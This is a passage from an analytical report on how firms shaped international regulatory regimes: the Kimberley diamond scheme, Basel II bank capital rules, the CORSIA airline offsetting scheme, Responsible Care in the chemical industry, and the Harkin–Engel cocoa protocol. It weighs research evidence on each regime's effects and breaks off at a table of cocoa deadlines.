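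Ian Heffernan's unpublished 2016 paper, *Peace Diamonds*, found that the scheme reduced conflict. Heffernan compared countries that have river diamonds with a synthetic control group, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble them before the scheme began. The method is reasonable, but comparing whole countries makes it even harder to separate the scheme's effect from the end of a national war. Its support for the grid study is not fully independent, since both cover many of the same wars.

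The grid study's numbers do not seem to have changed since January 2024. An earlier version, Binzel, Fehr and Link (2023), has the same abstract, and in June 2026 the economics index RePEc listed no journal version.

### Why "under 1 per cent" proves little

Jewellers and governments usually defend the scheme by saying that conflict diamonds are now less than 1 per cent of the trade. Brooks-Rubin heard this figure from a salesperson in a jewellery shop. Beevor (2024), in *A blunt tool for a delicate task*, notes that industry sources are among those who credit the scheme with greatly reducing the share.

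The share would have fallen even if the scheme had done nothing, because stones from the same riverbeds stop counting as conflict diamonds once a rebel movement makes peace or loses its mines. The scheme's definition also excludes violence by armies and police. IPIS and its co-authors call the figure an allegation. They report that members have applied the label only twice, to diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire in the second half of the 2000s and from the Central African Republic between 2013 and 2024.

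The figure stayed low during the second of these embargoes because the Central African Republic produced so few diamonds. According to production statistics that Binzel and colleagues compiled for 2004 to 2013, the country mined 0.23 per cent of the scheme's diamonds by weight and 0.43 per cent by value. At that level of output, the share would have been under 1 per cent even if rebels had mined every stone. Zimbabwe produced 2.9 per cent by weight in the same period. If half of those stones came from Marange, then Marange alone would have pushed the total above 1 per cent under a definition of conflict diamonds that covered the army's violence there.

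The members lifted the Central African embargo in November 2024, so they no longer apply the label to any diamonds. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* reports that Russia first put the question on the agenda when it chaired the scheme in 2020 and 2021. Brooks-Rubin supported the decision, but only because the embargo had failed. He points out that armed groups were still active, and that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, could sell diamonds there without breaking the scheme's rules because it worked for the government. (He also contributed to the IPIS critique, so the two are not independent judgements.)

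Nobody can directly count the conflict diamonds that smugglers have mixed with legal stones, even under the narrow definition. Cuadros (2025), in *A Reminder on Valentine's Day That Diamond Might Not Be Conflict Free*, writes that there is "still virtually no way of knowing" whether a diamond is connected to an atrocity. A low official share of conflict diamonds therefore doesn't show that the scheme worked, because the share could also be low if smuggling went undetected or a few wars ended.

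### How a lax scheme could still reduce fighting

A certificate scheme can hurt rebels even if some dealers still buy their diamonds. Before 2002, UN sanctions covered only certain countries, and smugglers could take stones to a neighbour that required no certificate of origin. Once nearly every producer and trading centre required certificates, smugglers needed a dishonest or careless dealer to pass the stones off as a local find. Some dealers would do this but would probably pay less because of the risk. Earlier research that Binzel and colleagues cite used price changes to show that river diamonds fuel fighting, so a lower price for rebels could plausibly reduce the fighting.

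Binzel and colleagues also draw on Nina Engwicht's research in Sierra Leone to argue that strict enforcement may matter less than it seems. A government that keeps rebels out of its diamond market, by formal or informal means, can achieve the scheme's purpose even if its paperwork is poor. It has a strong interest in keeping them out because they want to overthrow it, but much less reason to restrain its own soldiers.

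Trade figures give some support to this explanation. *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2022) finds that two countries trade more rough diamonds with each other when both belong to the scheme, but that the scheme reduces trade from countries with ongoing internal conflicts. Official figures leave out smuggling, however, so part of that trade may have shifted to smuggling instead of stopping.

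Armed groups can also turn to other sources of money. GI-TOC, a research group that studies organised crime, concludes that in the Central African Republic the scheme shifted them to other resources more than it reduced their funding. If fighting moved with them, it would distort the grid study, because battles would fall in diamond cells and rise in the cells used for comparison. There is little sign of this before 2010, since fighting hardly changed outside diamond areas and did not increase in gold areas. But the data end in 2013, the year the Central African embargo began.

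The study also measures only battles between armed groups. The database records soldiers' killings of unarmed diggers, such as those at Marange, separately as violence against civilians. The evidence is therefore about the scheme's first, narrow aim of making diamonds less useful to rebels. The scheme may well have partly achieved this despite its lax checks, because its ban on trade with outsiders made rebel diamonds harder to sell.

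## Rules that firms helped governments write: bank capital and airline emissions

Firms rarely have a vote in regimes that governments run, but the rules often depend on a measurement, and firms can gain a good deal by influencing how regulators make it. Basel II, a 2004 agreement on how much capital banks must hold, let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans. CORSIA, a United Nations scheme, makes airlines pay for emissions above a baseline that governments have changed twice since 2020.

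### Why regulators wanted new capital rules

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses that would otherwise fall on depositors and other lenders. Banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators want, because tax advantages and implicit government guarantees make borrowing cheaper. Lall (2012) points out in *From failure to failure* that even a tiny cut in capital requirements can be worth billions of dollars to a very large bank.

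The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from rich countries, set the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. Under Basel I, a bank needed capital worth 8 per cent of any loan to a company, however sound the company was. Loans to riskier companies earned more interest but required no more capital, so banks had a reason to make them. Banks also moved loans off their books by packaging them into securities. Capital levels rose after Basel I took effect but were falling again by the late 1990s.

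In September 1998 the Committee announced a review. Its stated aims included keeping the overall level of capital in the banking system at least as high as it was and making competition between banks more equal. Regulators therefore had their own reasons for wanting capital to follow risk more closely, but they did not set out to reduce it.

### The internal-ratings formula

Basel II gave smaller banks a standard table of risk weights, partly based on credit agencies' ratings. Large banks could apply to use the internal ratings-based approach, in which the bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default and a formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve the bank's system, so this was not pure self-certification. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the formula. For a loan to a company,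 it amounts to

*K = LGD × [N(z) − PD] × m*

where

*z = [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] / √(1 − R)*

- *K* is the capital that the bank must hold, as a share of the loan.
- *PD*, the probability of default, is the share of borrowers with this rating that the bank expects to default in an average year.
- *LGD*, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted during a downturn.
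- *N* turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and *G* does the reverse.
- *R* measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. For large companies it runs from 12 per cent for the riskiest to 24 per cent for the safest.
- 0.999 is the confidence level. Supervisors want the capital to be enough in all but one year in a thousand.
- *m* adjusts for the length of the loan. It equals *[1 + (M − 2.5)b] / (1 − 1.5b)*, where *M* is the number of years left and *b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 ln PD)²*. Long loans need more capital because the borrower has more time to deteriorate.

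*N(z)* is the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts *PD* because banks should already cover average losses through interest and provisions.

The table shows what happens if a bank halves its estimate of the chance that a large company will default on a loan, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The loan is for €1 million, with two and a half years left to run and a loss given default (LGD) of 45 per cent.

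| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the economy (*R*) | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the very bad year, *N(z)* | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year, after multiplying by LGD | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Less the average loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity adjustment (*m*) | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required (*K*) | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Capital for the €1 million loan | €73,900 | €55,700 |

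Halving the estimated average default rate cuts the capital requirement by only a quarter, mainly because defaults in a very bad year don't halve with it. With that cut, €1 million of capital could support about €18 million of such loans instead of €13.5 million. Banks on the advanced version of the approach also estimate loss given default (LGD), and halving that estimate would halve the requirement.

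A supervisor would struggle to show that the lower estimate was wrong. Defaults cluster in bad years, so most years have below-average default rates. Under the formula's assumptions, if the true average rate is 1 per cent, then in half of all years fewer than 0.5 per cent of such borrowers default. A bank with several good years of records could therefore honestly believe the lower estimate. The Basel Committee chose its high confidence level partly to allow for such errors.

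Banks' own numbers also influenced the part of the formula that supervisors set. For household loans, the Committee worked backwards from large banks' internal capital figures and supervisors' records of past losses to find correlations that would roughly reproduce them.

### How the banks got their models accepted

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby group for large American and European banks, began pressing regulators to recognise banks' own risk measurements in November 1997. Regulators were sceptical. At the conference where the Committee announced its review, Bank of England economists presented a study that found "significant hurdles" to the idea because banks' ratings were not transparent. Two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks had less advanced rating systems than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft, in 1999, covered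 the idea in a few paragraphs.

The IIF kept lobbying in private, and in February 2000 it published a report on how robust the models were. By the middle of that year, according to Lall, every member of the Committee had been persuaded. The Committee's credit-risk group started working informally with the IIF on the details. In January 2001 the Basel Committee published a separate consultation document on the idea, *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach*.

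The vice-president of an American community banking association told Lall that small banks got involved too late, when the modelling approach was "already set in stone". India's central bank warned that banks in developing countries, which could not qualify to use models, would need significantly more capital. When five large developing countries complained at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, the Committee's chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

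Lall thinks the large banks won because they got involved first. They had friends on the Committee, one of whose former chairmen had co-founded the IIF, and the IIF had a group ready to advise on Basel II before negotiations began. Early choices then became expensive to reverse because banks had spent heavily on new systems. National legislatures might have reopened the question, but few legislators could understand such technical rules.

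The results went against the Committee's aims. An official trial in the United States found that capital requirements would drop by an average of 15.5 per cent at banks using the advanced approach. A trial published by the Committee in 2006 found that requirements would fall by up to 26.7 per cent for such banks and rise by 1.7 per cent for those using the standard table.

Other provisions changed in the same direction. The 1999 draft gave top-rated securities made from packaged loans a risk weight of 20 per cent. After bank lobbies called the charges excessive, the Committee cut the weight to 7 per cent for banks using models but left it at 20 per cent for other banks. It also dropped a proposed charge for the risks of credit derivatives. A former member of the Committee told Lall that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

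### How much the lobbying explains

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations and reached a more cautious conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee, but access did not always bring influence, and influence sometimes made the rules stricter. In a doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young 2010), Young compared lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level, and found that conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded and that success required a fragile combination of conditions.

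Conflict between firms may help explain how lobbying can lead to stricter rules. During the later talks on Basel III, credit unions asked for an extra capital requirement on the largest banks, which had gained an advantage over them. Lall says they asked too late to have much effect.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Lall examines a few provisions on which the industry largely got its way, so those cases can't show how often lobbying works. Young also covers campaigns that failed. But a bank that lost several arguments over details could still benefit substantially overall if it won the right to use its own ratings.

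Regulators also had a reason to reward banks for adopting models, because they thought models would improve risk management. In the 2004 text, the Basel Committee reserved the right to multiply model-based results by a scaling factor. The factor was meant to keep overall capital broadly the same while still giving banks an incentive to use the advanced approaches. The Committee later chose a factor of 1.06, which would raise both results in the loan example by 6 per cent, much less than the reductions found in the trials.

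Leaked votes from the Committee give more direct evidence of whose interests regulators represented. *The political economy of financial regulation* combines these votes with public speeches on Basel II and Basel III. A regulator was 30 per cent more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. Opposition from smaller banks had no such effect, even where they collectively had a larger market share. The effect came from regulators who had previously worked in large banks, so it is harder to explain by concern for the national economy alone. These regulators may still have shared the banks' way of thinking about risk rather than done them favours.

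Basel II comes closer to capture than the Kimberley Process. The banks asked for internal ratings, regulators changed their minds after sustained lobbying, and the predicted effect contradicted the accord's stated purpose. But regulators themselves wanted rules that were more sensitive to risk. The combination of greater freedom and less capital is the easiest part to attribute to the banks.

### Different answers for the same loans

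Regulators had early evidence that banks' models could produce different results. In 1995 the Basel Committee asked banks to use their models to calculate the capital needed for an identical set of trading assets. Lall reports that the results differed significantly, even after the Committee had allowed for the apparent causes. The Committee still accepted the use of such models.

After the financial crisis, the Committee ran a similar test on loans. It asked 32 large banks to rate the same hypothetical borrowers, and reported in July 2013 that the banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent, differences in judgement alone could move the reported ratio by up to 2 percentage points in either direction, though the effect was smaller for most banks. In a separate comparison of banks' actual assets, the Committee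 attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights to differences in what the banks owned.

These tests don't show that banks cheated. Large companies, banks and governments rarely default, so even an honest modeller has little data. But a bank that can choose between several defensible estimates of risk has a reason to prefer the lowest. Lall cites a calculation that before the crisis, some large banks reported core capital of 10 per cent of risk-weighted assets when their equity was only 2 per cent of unweighted assets.

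Basel III, agreed in 2010, raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and a further buffer brought the total to 7 per cent. But the Committee at first still let banks calculate the risk weights with their own models. The IIF had predicted that a 2-point rise in capital requirements would cut output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1 per cent by 2015. The regulators estimated that such a rise would cut output by 0.38 per cent over five years.

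By 2016 the Committee was proposing to go further and overhaul the credit-risk rules that applied to about 70 per cent of assets at the most sophisticated banks. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* predicted that the Committee would eventually abolish internal models. The IIF and another bank lobby suggested other ways to reduce the variation, according to a trade article reprinted by Credit Benchmark (2017). A group that pools banks' data added that default estimates had already converged over the previous five years.

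### The floor under the models

In December 2017 the regulators compromised. Banks lost the right to estimate loss given default (LGD) for loans to the largest companies and to other banks, but they could still estimate the probability of default. The Committee also introduced an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard table would give. European regulators, whose banks relied heavily on models, had resisted a higher figure.

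In the standard table, a loan to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100 per cent, which means capital of 8 per cent. The full floor is 72.5 per cent of that, or 5.8 per cent. A bank that held only loans like the one in the example would therefore have to raise its capital from 5.57 to 5.8 per cent. Halving the default estimate would still reduce the bank's requirement, but halving it again would not reduce the requirement further.

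The floor is not yet fully in force in 2026. During the pandemic, the Committee postponed its planned completion from 2027 to 2028. European Union law sets the floor at 55 per cent for 2026 and raises it to 72.5 per cent in 2030. At 55 per cent, the minimum for the example loan is 4.4 per cent, so the floor has no effect on it. Britain postponed its version until January 2027. American law has been stricter in this respect since 2010, because the largest banks must meet the full standard requirement even if their models produce a lower one.

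In a further concession, Europe lets banks use a weight of 65 instead of 100 per cent for unrated companies when calculating the floor, until the end of 2032, if they estimate the company's chance of default at no more than 0.5 per cent. The example loan would then need only about 3.8 per cent capital under the full floor, well below the 5.57 per cent that the model already requires. Whether a company qualifies therefore depends on the bank's own estimate, though the floor was supposed to limit the effect of such estimates.

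The international rules still include models, and the Basel Committee's current *IRB approach* sets out how banks should turn internal ratings into capital requirements. The floor shows that regulators could partly undo an early victory for the banks, contrary to the strongest reading of Lall's argument. But agreeing on it took a financial crisis and a decade of negotiation, and it will take full effect in Europe 26 years after Basel II.

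### A global scheme in place of Europe's

Airlines, like banks, operated under rules that many governments had to agree on, but they also faced the threat of separate rules from one large market, the European Union. In 2012 the EU extended its Emissions Trading System (ETS), which requires companies to hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, to flights into and out of Europe. Other governments objected to European charges on their airlines, and the United States Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American carriers to comply.

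The EU soon limited the system to flights within Europe to give governments time to negotiate a worldwide measure at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. GreenAir News notes that this exemption, known as "stop-the-clock", runs until 31 December 2026.

Airlines also wanted a single global measure, because one rule is cheaper to follow than many. In June 2013 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents most of the world's large airlines, called for a mandatory offsetting scheme, which would let airlines emit more if they paid for reductions elsewhere. ICAO's member governments adopted such a scheme in 2016, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

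The airlines had asked for offsetting three years before governments chose it. But it was governments that stopped Europe from charging foreign airlines, and their main argument was about sovereignty. These governments would probably have opposed a strict global charge even without lobbying. Offsetting suited both airlines and governments, which had different reasons for wanting to avoid the European system.

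### What an airline owes

CORSIA covers flights between participating countries. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026, after which most countries with large aviation sectors are supposed to take part. GreenAir News reported in July 2026 that China, India and Brazil had not yet joined.

An airline's duty depends mainly on how much the whole sector has grown. ICAO calculates a growth factor each year:

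*growth factor = (sector's emissions − baseline) / sector's emissions*

Each airline multiplies its emissions on covered routes by this factor and must buy and cancel that many offset units. Each unit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that someone else has avoided or removed. If the sector emits 100 million tonnes and the baseline is 85 million, the factor is 15 per cent. An airline that emits 10 million tonnes must then buy 1.5 million units, whether it has grown or shrunk.

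This gives airlines little reason to cut their own emissions. If the airline in the example cuts its fuel emissions by a tonne, it avoids buying only 0.15 of a unit, ignoring a tiny effect on the sector's total. At an assumed price of $20 per unit, it saves $3. Under the European system, it would save a whole allowance. The incentive is low because CORSIA was designed to offset growth above a baseline. That design also makes the scheme much cheaper for airlines than a charge on every tonne.

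### Moving the baseline

The 2016 agreement set the baseline at the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. The pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, which would have produced a very low baseline and large bills for airlines once passengers returned. IATA asked to use 2019 alone. In June 2020 ICAO's governing council agreed to this for the scheme's pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023.

In October 2022 governments changed the baseline again, to 85 per cent of 2019 emissions for 2024 to 2035. The table illustrates the effect by showing how much airlines would have to offset. It assumes that the sector emitted 100 units in 2019 and 40 in 2020, roughly in line with the pandemic's impact.

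| Sector's emissions in the year | Original rule (baseline 70) | 2020 decision (baseline 100) | 2022 decision (baseline 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| 110 | 40 | 10 | 25 |

The 2020 decision meant that airlines had nothing to offset during the three-year pilot phase, because emissions stayed below their 2019 level. They had to report their emissions but not pay for any, so the scheme was a weak regime by the definition used here.

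Airlines had a reasonable argument, however, because nobody in 2016 had meant to include a pandemic in the baseline. If emissions had grown by 4 per cent in 2020, the baseline would have been 102, and a later level of 110 would have required only 8 units of offsets. Even the 2019 baseline was slightly stricter than governments had expected in 2016, and the 2022 baseline was much stricter. Many governments were also paying to keep their airlines in business in 2020, so they had their own reason to avoid adding to the airlines' costs.

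The 2022 decision raised obligations but weakened another part of the scheme. Under the original plan, from 2033 at least 70 per cent of an airline's obligation would have depended on its own growth, but governments reduced this to 15 per cent. The change helped fast-growing airlines, often from developing countries, at the expense of slow-growing ones, so it is hard to see it as a victory for the industry as a whole.

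Airlines now have to pay for offsets. IATA (2026) launched an alliance to increase the supply of eligible units to between 225 and 250 million by spring 2027. That range is probably roughly the total obligation for 2024 to 2026, which would be around 80 million tonnes of offsets a year.

### What the offsets are worth

Those payments help the climate only if the units represent real reductions. A wind farm that would have been built anyway, for example, can sell offsets without reducing emissions. Buyers and sellers both benefit if a project overestimates its reductions, so neither has much reason to question the estimate.

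*Systematic Assessment of the Achieved Emission Reductions of Carbon Crediting Projects* (Probst et al., 2024) reviewed studies of projects that had produced about a fifth of all carbon credits issued, and estimated that less than 16 per cent of the projects' credits represented real emission reductions. The figure was about 11 per cent for cleaner cooking stoves and 25 per cent for projects to prevent deforestation.

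CORSIA's units may well be better than that average. ICAO accepts only certain programmes and excludes some types of project. For units used from 2024, the country that hosts the project must promise not to count the same reduction towards its own climate target. This prevents two parties from claiming one reduction, but the reduction might have happened anyway. If airlines emitted 100 against a baseline of 85 and only half of their units represented real reductions, they would offset 7.5 of the 15 above the baseline.

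European Union law required the European Commission to assess whether CORSIA's ambition and environmental integrity were in line with the Paris climate agreement, and whether participating countries accounted for more than 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. The Commission concluded that CORSIA had not met these criteria.

### Europe's partial return

On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed to extend the ETS again. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) gives as a reason that CORSIA "has not been sufficiently strengthened yet". From 2029 the ETS would cover flights leaving the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for airports up to 5,000 kilometres from the largest airport in the centre of the EU, which GreenAir News takes to be Frankfurt. Flights to more distant airports would remain under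 CORSIA alone. Airlines could deduct what they had paid under CORSIA, to avoid paying twice for the same emissions.

Under the proposal, airlines would need allowances for a flight from Paris to Dubai but not for one from Paris to New York. According to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026), the Commission chose the distance limit because passengers on longer routes could most easily switch to hubs outside Europe. If all departing flights had to pay, a traveller from Paris to Bangkok could avoid most of the charge by changing planes in Dubai. The proposal would exempt the direct flight to Bangkok but still charge for the flight to Dubai.

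The distance also leaves out every American and Chinese airport. The campaign group Transport & Environment thinks this reduces the risk of retaliation. Its paper *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* estimates that the system would cover about 59 per cent of emissions from flights departing from Europe. The American government still told Reuters that it was "deeply concerned". Governments outside Europe therefore seem to have limited the proposal at least as much as airlines did.

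DLA Piper's *EU ETS expansion* (2026) reported in June that 15 airlines and some member states already opposed the extension, before the Commission had published it. After publication, IATA said it was "deeply frustrated" and called for full support for CORSIA. ACI EUROPE, the airports' association, took a similar position in *Revised EU ETS aviation proposal heads in the wrong direction* (2026) but asked for a strengthened CORSIA. ICAO also objected and warned of duplicate measures, as Lecca (2026) reported in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*. Its complaint about double charging is weaker given the deduction.

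That October, IATA's *Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework* (2026) called the scheme a landmark and urged governments to reinforce its foundations. Airlines have supported CORSIA most strongly when the alternative was the ETS, as one would expect if they see CORSIA mainly as protection from something more expensive.

The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. If they do, the Commission will assess CORSIA again in 2032. If CORSIA is working well, the Commission could then withdraw the ETS from most of the added routes. If not, it could consider extending the ETS to all departing flights. Airlines would therefore have a reason to accept a stricter CORSIA to escape the ETS. But the threat is less definite than the reward. The SASHA Coalition, which campaigns for cleaner aviation and shipping,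 points out in its *EU ETS proposal* that the legal text spells out only what happens if the Commission is satisfied.

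## Voluntary codes in place of law: chemicals and cocoa

Firms influenced the rules on bank capital and airline emissions, but it was governments that adopted them. The chemical and chocolate industries instead offered their own codes when lawmakers were considering stepping in. The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, followed the Bhopal disaster of 1984. In the Harkin–Engel Protocol of 2001, chocolate companies promised to work towards ending the worst forms of child labour on West African cocoa farms. Researchers have since measured outcomes in both industries in some detail.

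### A code about procedures

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985. Chemical associations have since introduced it in nearly 70 economies, according to the European industry's guide to the scheme, Cefic's *Responsible Care Management Framework* (2025). The national versions differ, and *Voluntary Codes* notes that in many countries a firm can belong to the chemical association without adopting the code. The main evaluations come from the United States, where chemical plants have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987.

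The American industry adopted the code in October 1989, when its reputation was poor. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry also expected stricter regulation after Bhopal and a later leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*.

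Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to commit to ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These specified the procedures and staff a firm should have, but not how much it could pollute. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a firm could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so.

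### Who joins a code without penalties

A code that nobody enforces may appeal most to firms with something to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. A careless firm gets the same badge as a careful one and gains more from it, because it has more to fear from campaigners, courts and regulators. Once it has joined and the pressure on it has eased, it may also make less effort than before, which economists call moral hazard. Both problems depend on outsiders being unable to tell members apart.

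King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, looked for these effects in 3,606 American plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each line of business and each year. A plant that released more counted as dirty for its kind. A firm's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants given more weight.

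Dirtier firms were indeed likelier to be members. The firms that took part in 1990 polluted more than similar firms in the same lines of business, and they also tended to work in dirtier lines. They were larger and better known as well, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies they recognised.)

This is only partial evidence of adverse selection, because most of these firms already belonged to the association when it made the code compulsory. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean firms left.

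Members did not clean up faster than non-members. In the main analysis, members' record relative to similar plants improved more slowly than non-members' did. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically reliable, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut releases faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing campaigners' attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

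### Separating the code from its members

If firms joined the code because they found it hard to cut pollution, the code would not be to blame for their slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this problem with a larger dataset covering 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

Their method, instrumental variables, relies on something that pushes a firm into the code without otherwise affecting pollution at the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey makes Dow clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to make some of the improvements. But membership also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, which faces no such pressure. If pollution at the Louisiana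 plant then changes compared with pollution at similar plants outside the code, the code is a likely reason.

Firms with a single plant have no other plants to compare, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used other predictors of membership, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. Pollution across all plants in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining the code offset roughly four years of decline.

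The absence of any benefit is more certain than the exact figure. The draft used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee. Its estimates for the average plant ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase, so the code may have had no effect. In a simple comparison in the draft, members were about 20 per cent above other firms, but correcting for which firms joined reduced the difference to between 3 and 5 per cent. Adverse selection would explain much of the original gap.

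The method also assumes that cleaning up in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. If Dow's engineers shared what they learned in New Jersey, pollution in Louisiana would have fallen for reasons unrelated to the code, and the study would have made the code look better than it was.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that a code against pollution could increase it because firms used membership as a substitute for cutting pollution. The government may also have treated members more leniently. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that members had fewer planned workplace-safety inspections than other firms, though their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. The study did not cover environmental inspections, but it shows that firms could get official credit for a code that did not require them to prove anything.

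### Adding outside auditors

To address the lack of checks, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced in 2002 that members would have to hire accredited outside auditors. When asked about the research that year, the industry's Terry Yosie told Duke's student newspaper that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes (The Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The audits started in 2005, and every member had to complete one by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

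The audits seem to have made little difference to pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other firms before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a sample of 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

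The likely reason is that the auditors checked management systems. A firm had to show that it set goals and reviewed its progress, but it still chose the goals. This fits Darnall and colleagues' point about ecolabels that good monitoring can't make up for a weak standard. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox had helped the code achieve its promise. The later studies suggest that this assessment was too favorable.

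Meanwhile, government rules had expanded to cover 75 per cent of the code's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. If the industry had hoped to prevent regulation, it succeeded only for a while. Once the law required most of the same things of every firm, members had even less reason to behave differently from non-members.

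### Better results on accidents

The strongest evidence for the code comes from two of its critics, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. Their 2013 paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar data and again corrected for who joined. It found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same. Even the smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

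*Irresponsible Care*, a report by the campaign group U.S. PIRG, counted more than 25,000 accidents at member companies' sites between 1990 and 2003 and found no decline. But it looked only at members, so its figures can't show whether accidents would have been more common without the code.

The code may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because firms bear much of the damage from accidents themselves. An explosion can destroy the plant and injure its workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Firms that already want to avoid accidents can benefit from sharing advice, even if nobody punishes those who ignore it. But the code gave firms little reason to spend money on reducing pollution that mostly harmed other people.

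### A chocolate label becomes a protocol

In 2000 journalists reported that traffickers were selling children to work on West African cocoa farms. The next year the United States House of Representatives voted to give the Food and Drug Administration $250,000 to develop a label for chocolate made without child slave labour. The Senate never took up a matching bill, partly because the industry had negotiated an alternative with members of Congress, labour groups and the International Labour Organization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Labor in West African Cocoa Production* (2005).

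The alternative was a voluntary protocol, which people named after Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel. Eight of the industry's biggest companies made the commitment, according to Fortune (2020). The companies agreed to:

- acknowledge the problem publicly and draw up a plan of action;
- form an advisory group to investigate labour practices;
- sign a joint statement on ending the worst forms of child labour and finding alternatives for the children;
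- set up a joint programme of research, with independent monitoring and public reporting;
- create a foundation to run projects in cocoa-growing areas;
- develop an industry-wide certification process by July 2005.

The term "worst forms" comes from an international labour treaty and covers slavery and trafficking, but also hazardous work such as carrying heavy loads or spraying pesticides. The Protocol therefore covered more than the label, which concerned only slavery.

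By 2005 the industry had completed the first five steps, but certification mattered most, because it was supposed to ensure that cocoa and chocolate were produced without abusive child labour. The Protocol did not settle who would certify this or how. The job eventually went to the governments of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, which surveyed working conditions on farms, partly with industry money. Independent verifiers would check the surveys.

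The industry called this certification process "an unprecedented effort" in *Certification for Cocoa Farming* (2007), a paper for researchers at Tulane University. But the surveys measured how many children worked in an area, so they could not show whether a particular bag of beans was produced without child labour. The two politicians and the industry acknowledged in a joint statement (Harkin and Engel 2008) that this was "not the same as product certification". A government could complete the process in full even if it found that child labour was widespread.

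### Four deadlines

| Deadline | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Certification across the industry | Small pilot projects in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana |
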